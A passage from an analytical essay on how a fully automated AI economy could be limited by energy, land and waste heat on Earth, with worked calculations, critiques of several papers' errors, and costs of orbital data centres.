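Herrmann-Pillath's better argument is that cheaper operations encourage people to run more of them. Total energy use is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one takes. If chips become ten times as efficient, total energy use halves if the number of operations grows fivefold, but triples if it grows thirtyfold. Economists call this increase in use a rebound, and total energy use rises when a 1% fall in the price of computing increases its use by more than 1%.

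Saving electricity doesn't by itself make computing much cheaper. The accelerator in the earlier example has to earn about $1.50 an hour to pay for itself and uses 14 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it needed a tenth of the power, its running cost would fall by only 8%, far too little to increase use tenfold. Energy use rises when advances that save power also provide far more computation per dollar spent on chips, as they have for decades.

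Past forecasts have gone wrong by underestimating efficiency. The energy analyst Amory Lovins recalls in McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* that a widely quoted forecast in 1999 was that computers would need half of American electricity by 2020. The actual share was a few per cent. More recently, though, efficiency hasn't kept up with demand, and data centres' electricity use is rising quickly. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) added AI computing to a large model of energy and climate. In its scenarios for the United States, growth in electricity demand depended on how quickly efficiency improved and how strongly users responded, and wasn't proportional to growth in AI services.

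Whether efficiency lowers total energy use also depends on what is in short supply. When chips are scarce, more efficient ones lower total energy use because companies can't get enough extra chips to offset the savings. When power is scarce, as it is for many developers now waiting for grid connections, companies use all the power they can get, so more efficient chips increase the amount of computing but leave total energy use unchanged. The same would be true of a machine economy that had filled its available land with solar panels.

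Better chips would also do little to reduce energy use in heavy industry, where most of the growth Binder describes takes place. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry requires, and decades of engineering have hardly narrowed the gap. So even if computing took almost no energy, making the machines would still take a great deal.

### How much room there is on Earth

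Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) using energy available on Earth. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate. Their share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of about 300,000-fold. Capturing all the Sun's output in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

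The 3,000-fold increase would leave little room for people. The world generates 3.3 TW of electricity on average, so 3,000 times that is about 10,000 TW, while Binder's film would yield only about 6,000 TW if it covered all the land on Earth. The 100 TW that panels could produce without moving onto farmland is 30 times today's electricity supply, and the 300 TW with floating panels is 90 times. With the hundredfold larger share, chip production could grow by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Reaching Forethought's five orders of magnitude would also require farmland, forests and much more of the ocean.

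Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation for robots. If robots were as efficient as human bodies, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, or more than 12,000 for every person. That would also take about 10,000 TW.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) mentions a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate that put AI's contribution to American GDP at about 1% over a decade. Binder objects that this analysis assumes AI will stay as it was in 2023. But his own calculation applies to AGI, which doesn't exist yet. He says that current systems are not close to it and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

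The economists' main argument is that the tasks machines can't do limit total output. Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain limited by its weakest links. In their model of past growth, productivity grows much more slowly when no new tasks are automated, even though machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do. Binder replies that workers would move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could do that one, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining tasks, which may be the hardest ones.

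The same reasoning suggests roughly when weak links would protect farmland. If energy use rises in proportion to output, a 20-fold expansion would need 400 TW, four times what solar panels could supply without taking farmland. If people still had to do one task in five, output could grow only fivefold, and energy use would reach about 100 TW. So unless growth stopped for another reason, the need for human workers would keep a solar-powered machine economy off farmland only if at least a fifth of all work could not be automated.

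Chips could be one such reason. Data centres are a small part of Binder's economy, so making them more expensive barely slows its growth. But his tables combine products into whole industries, which can hide a single product whose production is hard to speed up. For example, only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains parts from a long chain of specialised suppliers. A shortage of such equipment would probably delay growth by years at the start, but matter less once AI systems could design and build it.

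Slow construction has a bigger effect in the model. If buildings take two years to come into use, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, even if equipment arrives immediately. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and a new mine often takes more than ten.

Much of that time goes on permits and legal disputes, which robots can't speed up. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, concludes that the United States could physically build the gas supply and power stations that AI needs this decade, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Binder thinks regulation would delay growth rather than prevent it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be far richer and better armed than one that banned them. That is a strong incentive to allow them, but the data-centre pauses in Texas and hundreds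 of American localities show that governments sometimes turn investment away.

Growth this fast would also require enough demand, and people might not want twice as many goods every two years. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so consumer demand could support three or four doublings. Growth beyond that would need other buyers, such as states in an arms race or AI systems with aims of their own.

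Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine objections to growth above 30% a year, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They found none of them decisive and put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. Binder's calculation doesn't settle how likely such growth is, because it begins by assuming full automation. Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on an online forum made the same point, commenting that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

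Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows signs that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. It warns that such signs can be consistent with a coming explosion in economic growth without proving it will happen.

How fast energy use grows would matter a great deal for land. If the world's energy use grows by 2% a year, roughly the pace of recent decades, it will reach 100 TW in about 80 years. If the whole world followed Binder's path after full automation, energy use would reach that level in seven to ten years.

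## Waste heat and the temperature of the Earth

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it to space. The heat from today's energy use hardly affects the planet's temperature. But a machine economy might use hundreds of times as much energy, and if that came from fusion or fission, the heat could make much of the Earth too hot for people while the machines kept running.

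### The planet's energy balance

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight carries 1,360 W per square metre. The Earth catches a disc-shaped patch of this light, but its surface is a sphere with four times the disc's area, so the average is 340 W per square metre. Clouds, ice and bright land reflect about 30% of it, a share that scientists call the albedo. With *S* for sunlight and *A* for albedo, the planet absorbs

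$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A) = \frac{1360}{4} \times 0.7 = 238\ \text{W/m}^2$$

A surface at temperature *T*, in kelvin, radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If all this radiation reached space, the Earth would balance the 238 W it absorbs per square metre at 255 K, or −18 °C. The actual average surface temperature is about 288 K (15 °C), because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared radiation and send some of it back down. In effect, only about 61% of what the surface radiates escapes to space.

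Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add the heat that a civilisation releases:

$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A) + Q = \tau \sigma T^4$$

Here *Q* is the released heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth, and τ is the 61% that gets away. When *Q* rises, the Earth gains more energy than it radiates, so it warms until the two sides match again. A 1% rise in temperature, about 3 °C, increases the radiation by about 4%. Solving for the warming gives

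$$\Delta T = 288\left[\left(1+\frac{Q}{238}\right)^{1/4} - 1\right] \approx 0.3\,Q$$

so each extra watt per square metre warms the Earth by about 0.3 °C.

Climate scientists call extra heating of this kind a forcing. The 20 TW of waste heat that people release, spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, is a forcing of 0.04 W per square metre and warms the planet by about 0.01 °C. Greenhouse gases from human activity add 2.7 W per square metre, almost 70 times as much. The heat from all the world's data centres is a forcing of 0.0001 W per square metre.

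If energy use grew a hundredfold, to 2,000 TW, the forcing would be about 4 W per square metre, roughly the same as from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The formula gives a warming of 1.2 °C if the albedo and the greenhouse effect stay the same. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. With these feedbacks, the usual estimate is about 3 °C.

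Balbi and Lingam check their formula against a climate simulation in which the continental United States and western Europe release 1.2 W per square metre in 2100. The formula gives 0.36 °C of warming there, and the simulation 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This check is weaker than it looks because two errors in the formula partly cancel. The formula ignores the winds that carry heat out of a region, which makes its answer too high, and it ignores feedbacks, which makes it too low.

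The forcing from waste heat ends as soon as the machines switch off, and the surface begins to cool, whereas much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the air for centuries. Burning enough coal to double the carbon dioxide in the air would release about 5 × 10²² joules, and the extra gas would then trap more heat than that every year. A machine economy that burned fossil fuels would therefore overheat the planet through its emissions long before its direct heat mattered.

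The table shows how long energy use would take to grow a hundredfold and a thousandfold if growth were continuous. A thousandfold rise would produce a forcing of about 39 W per square metre, enough to warm the Earth by 11 °C before feedbacks.

| Growth in energy use | Years to 100 times today's use | Years to 1,000 times today's use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 460 | 690 |
| 2% a year, roughly the recent pace | 230 | 350 |
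| 15% a year | 31 | 46 |
| Doubling every two years | 13 | 20 |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 | 10 |

The energy balance gives the temperature that the Earth would eventually reach. With the fastest growth, the actual temperature would lag behind this, because the oceans have to warm too. Steady heating of 4 W per square metre would at first warm the surface by little more than 0.1 °C a year.

### Why the source of the energy matters

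Using fossil fuels, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the Earth, because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. This includes the heat that a power station loses while making electricity. A fission plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases two units of heat on site for every unit of electricity it delivers, and that unit also becomes heat when the customer uses it. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would be similar.

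Solar panels use energy that was already arriving. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. That is nearly right for wind, since friction eventually turns the energy of moving air into heat whether or not the air passes a turbine. But a solar panel is often darker than the ground it covers, and any sunlight it absorbs that the ground would have reflected adds heat.

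Suppose a solar panel reflects 10% of sunlight and turns 20% into electricity. If it covers desert sand that reflects 35%, it absorbs 25 percentage points more of the sunlight than the sand did. That is 1.25 units of extra heat for each unit of electricity. This figure already includes the heat from using the electricity, because the electricity comes from the sunlight that the panel absorbed.

| Source of electricity | New heat per unit of electricity used |
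|---|---|
| Fission plant, 33% efficient | 3.0 |
| Gas plant, 55% efficient, ignoring its emissions | 1.8 |
| Solar panels on bright desert | 1.25 |
| Solar panels on farmland that reflects 20% | 0.5 |
| Solar panels on dark sea | about 0 |
| Wind | about 0 |

The figures for panels on land are a little high, because the air and clouds would have absorbed some of the reflected sunlight on its way out.

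Balbi and Lingam's formula for solar power gives at most 0.3 units of heat per unit of sunlight that perfectly black panels collect. They note that this is a lower bound on the heat per unit of useful energy, since real panels turn only part of that sunlight into electricity. However, the formula also overstates the heat by using the whole planet's albedo of 30%. Most of that albedo comes from clouds, and a panel on the ground can't absorb light that a cloud has already reflected.

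The warming that solar power on Earth can cause also has an upper limit, unlike the warming from nuclear heat. If people covered the whole Earth in perfectly black panels, the planet would warm by a catastrophic 27 °C before feedbacks, according to the balance formula.

Deserts could supply 100 TW of solar power without using farmland, and this would add at most about 125 TW of heat. That is a forcing of 0.25 W per square metre, which would warm the planet by only about 0.2 °C with feedbacks. That many dark panels could still change winds and rainfall over the deserts and nearby regions. A solar-powered machine economy would therefore start to displace farms long before its heat threatened people worldwide.

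With nuclear power, by contrast, heat would become a problem before land did. Releasing 2,000 TW of heat, enough to cause 3 °C of additional warming, would provide about 670 TW of electricity. At the 1,600 W per square metre in Lovering and colleagues' comparison, the plants and mines would take about 420,000 square kilometres, equal to less than 1% of the world's farmland.

Fuel supplies would limit most non-solar energy sources before waste heat did. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists the energy in the world's fuel resources. At 2,000 TW, coal, oil and gas together would last about ten years, and uranium would last about a month in today's types of reactor. The deuterium in seawater, a fuel for fusion, would last about 250 million years. Serious planetary heating from energy use alone therefore requires either fusion plants, none of which yet runs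 commercially, or uranium extracted from seawater and used far more completely than in today's reactors.

### How long energy use could keep growing

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in the 1960s that heat from human energy use could match the energy from the Sun in less than 200 years. World energy use was then growing by about 5% a year. Growth has since slowed to about 2%, which more than doubles the time. Every later forecast has the same weakness, because the date depends much more on the assumed growth rate than on the physics.

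Balbi and Lingam start with the world's energy use in 1800, let it grow by 1, 2 or 3% a year, and compare the resulting warming with two thresholds. The lower threshold is 6 °C, because ecological models suggest that rapid warming of that size could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. They chose it over 12 °C, at which Sherwood and Huber estimated that large parts of the Earth would become uninhabitable for people and other placental mammals. The upper threshold is about 42 °C, at which so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans to space.

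The paper's main result is that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows by 1% a year. The 1,000 years are counted from the start of exponential growth, so more than 200 of them have already passed on Earth. Energy use has also grown faster than 1% a year since 1800. The table uses the paper's formula to show the time left from now for each of the three temperatures, starting at 20 TW.

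| Warming before feedbacks | Heat release needed | Times today's energy use | Years at 1% | Years at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 10,000 TW | 520 | 630 | 310 |
| 12 °C | 22,000 TW | 1,100 | 700 | 350 |
| 42 °C | 88,000 TW | 4,400 | 840 | 420 |

Feedbacks would bring these dates forward, though not by much. If 4 W per square metre eventually causes 3 °C of warming, then 6 °C would take 8 W per square metre, or about 200 times today's energy use. At 1% growth a year, the world would reach that in about 530 years instead of 630.

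Another calculation in the paper probably contains an error. Balbi and Lingam imagine a planet that starts with the least sunlight that can keep water liquid, and ask how much heat its inhabitants could add before it became too hot. They put the maximum at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. That corresponds to about 300 to 1,000 TW, which by their own formula would warm the Earth by only 0.2 to 0.6 °C. They seem to have expressed the change in sunlight as a multiple of the Earth's sunlight, but the formula needs watts per square metre. With the units corrected, the planet would reach the limit after roughly 1,400 years of 1% annual growth, instead of under 1,000. That is still a matter of centuries, so their main argument holds.

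AI could shorten the time if it made energy use grow faster. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin Limit. The time is

$$t = \frac{k}{r}$$

where *r* is the annual growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the number of times that energy use has to multiply. They put *k* at 10, which means growth of about 22,000-fold. At 1% a year this takes 1,000 years, and at 15%, the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity demand, it takes 67.

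The problem is that they apply the 15% growth rate to all human energy use, starting from 633 exajoules (633 × 10¹⁸ joules) a year, or 20 TW. Data centres used only about 1.7 exajoules in 2025. If their use grew by 15% a year, it would take 39 years to reach the world's current total. Starting from data centres' own use raises *k* to between 15 and 16, and the time to just over 100 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith's figures also conflict with each other. The two project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. But 15% annual growth in all energy use would make the total almost 50 times as large by then.

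A smaller mistake makes their time too long. A *k* of 10 implies that they started from 255 K, the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect, although the surface is already at 288 K. Correcting this lowers *k* to 9.3 and the time to 62 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) also points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it reached 100 °C. If data centres' energy use grew by 15% a year from its current level, the warming would reach 12 °C in about 86 years, not counting feedbacks. Few industries have grown nearly that fast for so long.

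In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), the economist Wim Naudé makes a similar calculation for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He first finds that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the Earth would reach boiling point in about 414 years. He then assumes that superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and multiplies this by 0.9, his figure for the correlation between economic growth and energy growth. Energy use then grows by 31.5% a year, and the Earth reaches boiling point about 30 years after superintelligence is invented. The paper also gives 26 years, which comes from dividing by 35% instead of 31.5%.

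Multiplying by a correlation isn't a sound way to predict energy use, because a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how much one rises when the other does. Energy use could grow half as fast as the economy and still have a correlation of 0.9 with it. In that case the 30 years would become 54.

The oceans would not boil on that date either, because all the heat that Naudé's economy had released by then would warm them by only about 4 °C if it mixed evenly. The surface would warm much faster than the deep water and could well become deadly, but boiling the oceans away would take far longer. Naudé notes that the Earth would probably become too hot for people long before it reached the boiling point. At his growth rate, energy use would reach 1,000 times today's level after about 22 years.

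These countdowns assume that nothing stops exponential growth. Rising fuel costs, land shortages or the heat itself would probably slow it first, and an industry that had begun to overheat the planet would face demands to stop. But if the machine economy doubled every two years, people would have little time to respond. Waste heat could rise from 0.4 W per square metre, which is hard to notice, to a dangerous 4 W per square metre in under seven years.

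### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, claim that the Earth could pass a critical limit within 6.5 years. They begin with the 0.3 °C that they say remains before global warming reaches 1.5 °C. Warming the climate system by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so this leaves room for 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently gains 1.36 W per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Dividing one by the other gives

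$$\frac{1.42 \times 10^{23}\ \text{J}}{2.19 \times 10^{22}\ \text{J a year}} \approx 6.5\ \text{years}$$

They describe the annual gain as waste heat that the Earth has failed to emit, but nearly all of it is heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. The heat from all human energy use is about 3% of the gain. Data centres released about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules in 2025, less than 0.01% of the gain. If they released no heat for the whole period, the countdown would lengthen by about five hours.

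Zhu and Zhu accept that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that AI's heat is a minor factor today, but they describe a future in which heat from computing cuts the time left before the limit to four or five years. To reach the limit in five years, AI would have to release an average of about 200 TW from the start, which is ten times what the world uses and more than 3,000 times what data centres use.

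The countdown is doubtful even as a forecast of greenhouse warming. It implies that the Earth is warming by about 0.46 °C a decade, well above the recent rate of roughly 0.25 °C. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target because the risks rise with temperature. Few scientists share Zhu and Zhu's expectation that the world's ecosystems will collapse together at that point.

They have a stronger case that AI's influence on the rest of the economy matters. In their first paper, they argue that AI could save far more energy than it uses, for example by planning better routes for the 40,000 or more large ships at sea. If AI cut the world's fuel use by 1%, it would save several times the energy that data centres consume, and reduce emissions as well. If it made the economy grow much faster on fossil fuels, the added carbon dioxide would do far more harm than the heat from the chips. The papers contain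 no measurements showing which effect will be larger.

### A million watts for each person

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, independent researcher Carl Shulman estimates how much energy a machine economy could use on Earth (Wiblin and Harris, 2024, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*). About 200,000 TW of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere. Collecting 5 to 10% of it would provide at least a million watts per person, or 8,000 TW for eight billion people. If machines became as efficient as biology, a million watts could run 50,000 AI systems equivalent to a human brain, at 20 W each, or 10,000 human-sized robots, at 100 W each.

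The effect on the climate would depend on how the economy obtained this power. If fusion released 8,000 TW of heat, the forcing would be about 16 W per square metre. That would warm the Earth by 4.6 °C before feedbacks and perhaps 12 °C with them. If people needed 8,000 TW of electricity and the plants converted a third of their heat to electricity, the total heat would be three times as great.

Shulman mainly has solar power in mind. At 10 W per square metre, today's solar farms would need 800 million square kilometres, more than the surface of the Earth, to supply 8,000 TW. He expects panels to become 40 to 50% efficient. At 40% efficiency and with average sunlight at the ground of 190 W per square metre, the panels alone would cover about 105 million square kilometres, which is a fifth of the Earth's surface, or 70% of its land.

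Panels that reflect 10% of the sunlight would add about 2,000 TW of heat if they were placed on land that reflects 20%. That is again close to 4 W per square metre and 3 °C of warming with feedbacks. Panels on the sea would add almost no heat, but they would shade nearly a third of the ocean and deprive the plankton beneath them of light. A million watts a person might therefore be possible without overheating the planet, but only by covering most of the land or a huge part of the sea. The same is true of the roughly 10,000 TW that Forethought, and Davidson and Hadshar, consider possible on Earth.

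Shulman recognises both problems, saying that too many nuclear plants would eventually boil the oceans and that a rich society might prefer to keep the seas free of solar platforms. He suggests moving industries that use a lot of energy, especially computing, into space. However, people would need to make that choice before machines had filled the Earth, and the machines' owners would have a reason to keep building on Earth as long as it was cheaper.

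### Temperatures that machines can tolerate

At 12 °C of warming, many densely populated regions would have wet-bulb temperatures that a resting person couldn't survive for long. In the hottest places, such as the area around the Persian Gulf, the danger would begin after 3 to 4 °C of warming. Heat would harm outdoor workers and crops at still lower temperatures. Yields of wheat and maize generally fall by several per cent for each degree of warming.

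The same warming would affect machines only modestly. Suppose a cooling system runs at 85 °C and the outside air warms from 30 to 45 °C. The temperature difference that drives heat out of the radiator shrinks from 55 to 40 degrees, so the operator needs a radiator about 1.4 times as large to remove the same heat. Solar panels would lose around 5% of their output, power stations would become slightly less efficient, and batteries would need more cooling, but none of this would stop the economy from growing.

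Extreme warming would harm machines too. At 42 °C of warming, the average surface temperature would be 57 °C, and hot afternoons would approach the temperatures at which many electronic parts fail. Floods, storms and dying forests would damage power lines and factories well before then. Even so, a machine economy could tolerate several times as much heat as people could. Owners who cared only about keeping their machines running would have no reason to limit warming to a level that was safe for people.

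This is only a possibility for now, because machines depend on human workers, who would suffer from the heat. Full automation would remove that protection.

### Shade, reflection and cooled shelters

A civilisation with 2,000 TW of power could do a lot to cool the planet, most directly by blocking some sunlight. Offsetting 4 W per square metre means reducing the sunlight the Earth absorbs by 1.7%, which a shade in space could do if it covered at least 2 million square kilometres. Crops could cope with that loss. But to offset fusion heat on the scale of Shulman's budget, the shade would have to block almost 7%, and it would have to block twice as much each time energy use doubled.

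Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would be cheaper. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, its sulphur cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. Offsetting 4 W per square metre would probably take tens of millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide every year. The particles fall out within a year or two, so if a war or political dispute stopped the spraying while the machines kept running, most of the warming would return within a decade or so.

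Neither method would restore the old climate everywhere. A shade cools the tropics most, since they get the most sunlight. Waste heat would be strongest around factories and power stations, including in winter and at night. Industrial regions could become much hotter even if the average temperature stayed the same.

Making the ground more reflective wouldn't be enough. White surfaces in a sunny desert might send an extra 80 W per square metre back to space, so offsetting 2,000 TW would take 25 million square kilometres of them. All the world's hot deserts cover only about 18 million. The white surfaces would also compete with solar panels for the same land.

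Removing carbon dioxide from the air would work better at first. Returning it to its pre-industrial level would reduce the forcing by about 2.3 W per square metre, enough to offset some 1,200 TW of waste heat, 60 times what people release now. This would require capturing roughly 2 trillion tonnes, including gas the oceans would release as the level fell. At about 9 gigajoules a tonne, similar to what today's machines use, the capture would take as much energy as a 2,000 TW economy uses in three or four months. But this could be done only once, because plants need carbon dioxide and would grow poorly if the level fell much further. If energy use were doubling every two years, it would use up that offset less than two years after passing 1,200 TW.

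All these remedies delay reaching the limit, but a growing economy would eventually have to stop increasing the heat it releases on Earth. Governments could cap the total heat released, perhaps with tradable quotas, or require new industry to be located off Earth.

People could also live in cooled buildings on a hotter planet. A well-insulated flat with an efficient air conditioner might need 500 W of electricity per person. Growing food from electricity, if that works at scale, would take about another 500 W. Keeping eight billion people cool and fed would then require 8 TW, or 0.1% of the power in Shulman's budget. This would add a negligible amount to the heat that made the cooled buildings necessary.

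Life in these shelters would be precarious, and most wild animals and plants would have no shelter at all. People now get much of what they need from rain, soil and open air, but in the shelters they would depend on electricity for nearly all of it. A power cut that is unpleasant today could kill everyone in a city in an afternoon. The machine economy could easily spare the power, but whether people received it would depend on who controlled the supply and what claim people had to a share.

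## Moving computation into space

A machine economy that kept growing on Earth would eventually run short of land and ways to lose heat. Space has continuous sunlight, no farms to displace and plenty of room to radiate heat. Some people therefore expect the competition on Earth to end once the machines move to space.

The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs* (2026), calls the competition for land "a transient situation". He starts from a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in one flask with the same food, and one species died out. People could lose out in the same way if AI systems covered the land with solar panels. But Bardi expects a boundary between people and machines similar to the one between trees and grass. Trees beat grass by shading it, but grass still covers the mountains above the treeline,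 where trees can't grow.

Clouds cut the output of solar panels in wet tropical forests by 40 to 60%, and panels also do badly at high latitudes and in monsoon regions. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Because the minerals needed to make panels and chips are limited, he expects AI systems to put this equipment where the sunlight is strongest, in deserts and above all in space. A panel in orbit near the Earth can receive 1,360 W per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 W at the best sites on the ground. People would keep the temperate and polar regions, though with fewer minerals, simpler technology and a smaller population.

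The analogy is weak because trees die above the treeline, whereas solar panels still work under cloudy skies but produce less power. At half the usual output, a hectare of panels would still generate 50 kW, compared with 1.5 kW of food energy from a wheat field. The panels would generate as much energy as was used to make them in about three years, then run for decades. Machines would therefore stay off cloudy farmland only while deserts or space were cheaper, which makes the cost of computing in space important.

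### How a computer loses heat in a vacuum

A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it can only radiate it. A flat radiator that faces empty space on both sides sheds

$$P = 2\varepsilon\sigma T^4$$

watts per square metre, where ε, the emissivity, compares the surface with a perfect radiator. With a good coating, ε is about 0.9. At 300 K this gives 830 W per square metre, so a 1 GW data centre would need 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. Panels that turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity yield 340 W per square metre, so it would also need about 3 square kilometres of them. A solar farm on Earth with the same average output would cover about 100.

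Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because the heat they shed rises with the fourth power of temperature.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Radiator area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W | 1.2 square km |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 1,210 W | 0.83 square km |
| 360 K (87 °C) | 1,710 W | 0.58 square km |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 W | 0.38 square km |

The radiator has to be cooler than the chips, which commonly run at 80 to 100 °C inside, so a realistic radiator temperature is about 60 °C (roughly 330 K). A heat pump could raise this to 400 K, but would probably increase the site's power use by about 40%. For a 1 GW site, that would reduce the radiator area by 0.3 square kilometres and require 1.3 square kilometres more solar panels. In low orbit, infrared from the Earth also warms the radiator. For a radiator at 300 K, this cancels about an eighth of the heat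 it sheds.

Moving the heat from the chips to the radiator is also hard. Google's chips can produce over 100,000 W per square metre, according to Information Age's *Pings in space*, so pipes have to spread the heat over an area at least a hundred times larger. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes building the computers into the solar panels, which would shorten the pipes. A thin black plate facing the Sun near the Earth and radiating from both sides settles at about 58 °C, a favourable temperature for this design. Using some of the sunlight to power a chip on the plate doesn't change the temperature, because that energy still ends up as heat.

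### What has flown so far

Companies have tested only a few chips in orbit. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a spacecraft with one Nvidia H100 chip and ran a Google language model on it. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on space data centres. Google built the satellite with the imaging company Planet and launched it on a SpaceX rocket, according to Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. Late that month, the satellite produced a haiku, which Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, describes as the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU (Google's own AI chip) in orbit.

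The solar panels on Google's Project Suncatcher satellite produce about 1 kW, a hundred-thousandth of what a 100 MW data centre uses. WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that the satellite carries four TPUs, which run for 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. UA.News' *Google TPU satellite writes haiku after entering operation* instead reports one TPU, which runs for about 20 minutes at a time because of limited power. Either way, the test shows that the chips work in orbit, but not that a large data centre could run there continuously. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them.

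SpaceX has much larger plans. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. The first must be in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The FCC declined to judge whether the plan would work. Operators sometimes ask for more satellites than they intend to launch, and only about 17,000 satellites are in orbit now (HeadTopics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026)).

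Hindustan Times' *The out-of-this-world plan to run AI from orbit* reports that SpaceX says on its website that its first computing satellite, AI1, will run an average of 120 kW of computing. The International Space Station sheds only 70 kW of heat through its six radiator arrays. A million AI1 satellites would provide 120 GW, equal to the capacity of all the world's data centres today.

According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), each satellite would have a 110-square-metre double-sided radiator and draw up to 250 kW. If each side has that area, the radiator would have to be at about 48 °C to shed 120 kW, which is reasonable, but at about 113 °C to shed 250 kW. The satellite could therefore probably run at peak power only in short bursts.

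### What launch price would make it pay

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, compares the cost of launching a power supply with the cost of electricity on Earth. It estimates that a recent Starlink communications satellite weighs 575 kg and produces 28 kW, or about 20 kg per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, a satellite that lasts five years would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt to launch. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt for electricity. At $3,600 per kilogram, which the paper uses as today's price, launch alone costs $14,700 a year per kilowatt.

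SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects AI satellites to weigh 10 kg per kilowatt, or 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). That is half the Starlink figure, although an AI satellite must also carry servers and large radiators. The table applies both figures to the 1.4 kW accelerator from the earlier examples. On Earth, the accelerator's electricity would cost about $6,100 over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

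| Launch price per kg | Launch cost at 20 kg per kW | Launch cost at 10 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | $103,000 | $50,000 |
| $1,500 | $43,000 | $21,000 |
| $500 | $14,000 | $7,000 |
| $200 | $5,700 | $2,800 |
| $30 | $860 | $420 |

Launch currently costs $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, according to *AI Data Centres In Space?* in The Free Press Journal. At the heavier weight, launching the accelerator would therefore cost more than the $40,000 needed to buy it and its share of the server and building. Launch would cost less than electricity on Earth only if the price fell below about $210 per kilogram at that weight, or $440 at Musk's lighter figure.

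This comparison makes space look cheaper than it is because it leaves out the cost of building the satellite. Electricity is also less than a tenth of the cost of running an accelerator on Earth, so even free power saves little. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reviewed four independent cost models, in which computing in orbit costs from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. (Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's licence.) A developer might still pay extra to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but a gas plant on site also avoids the wait.

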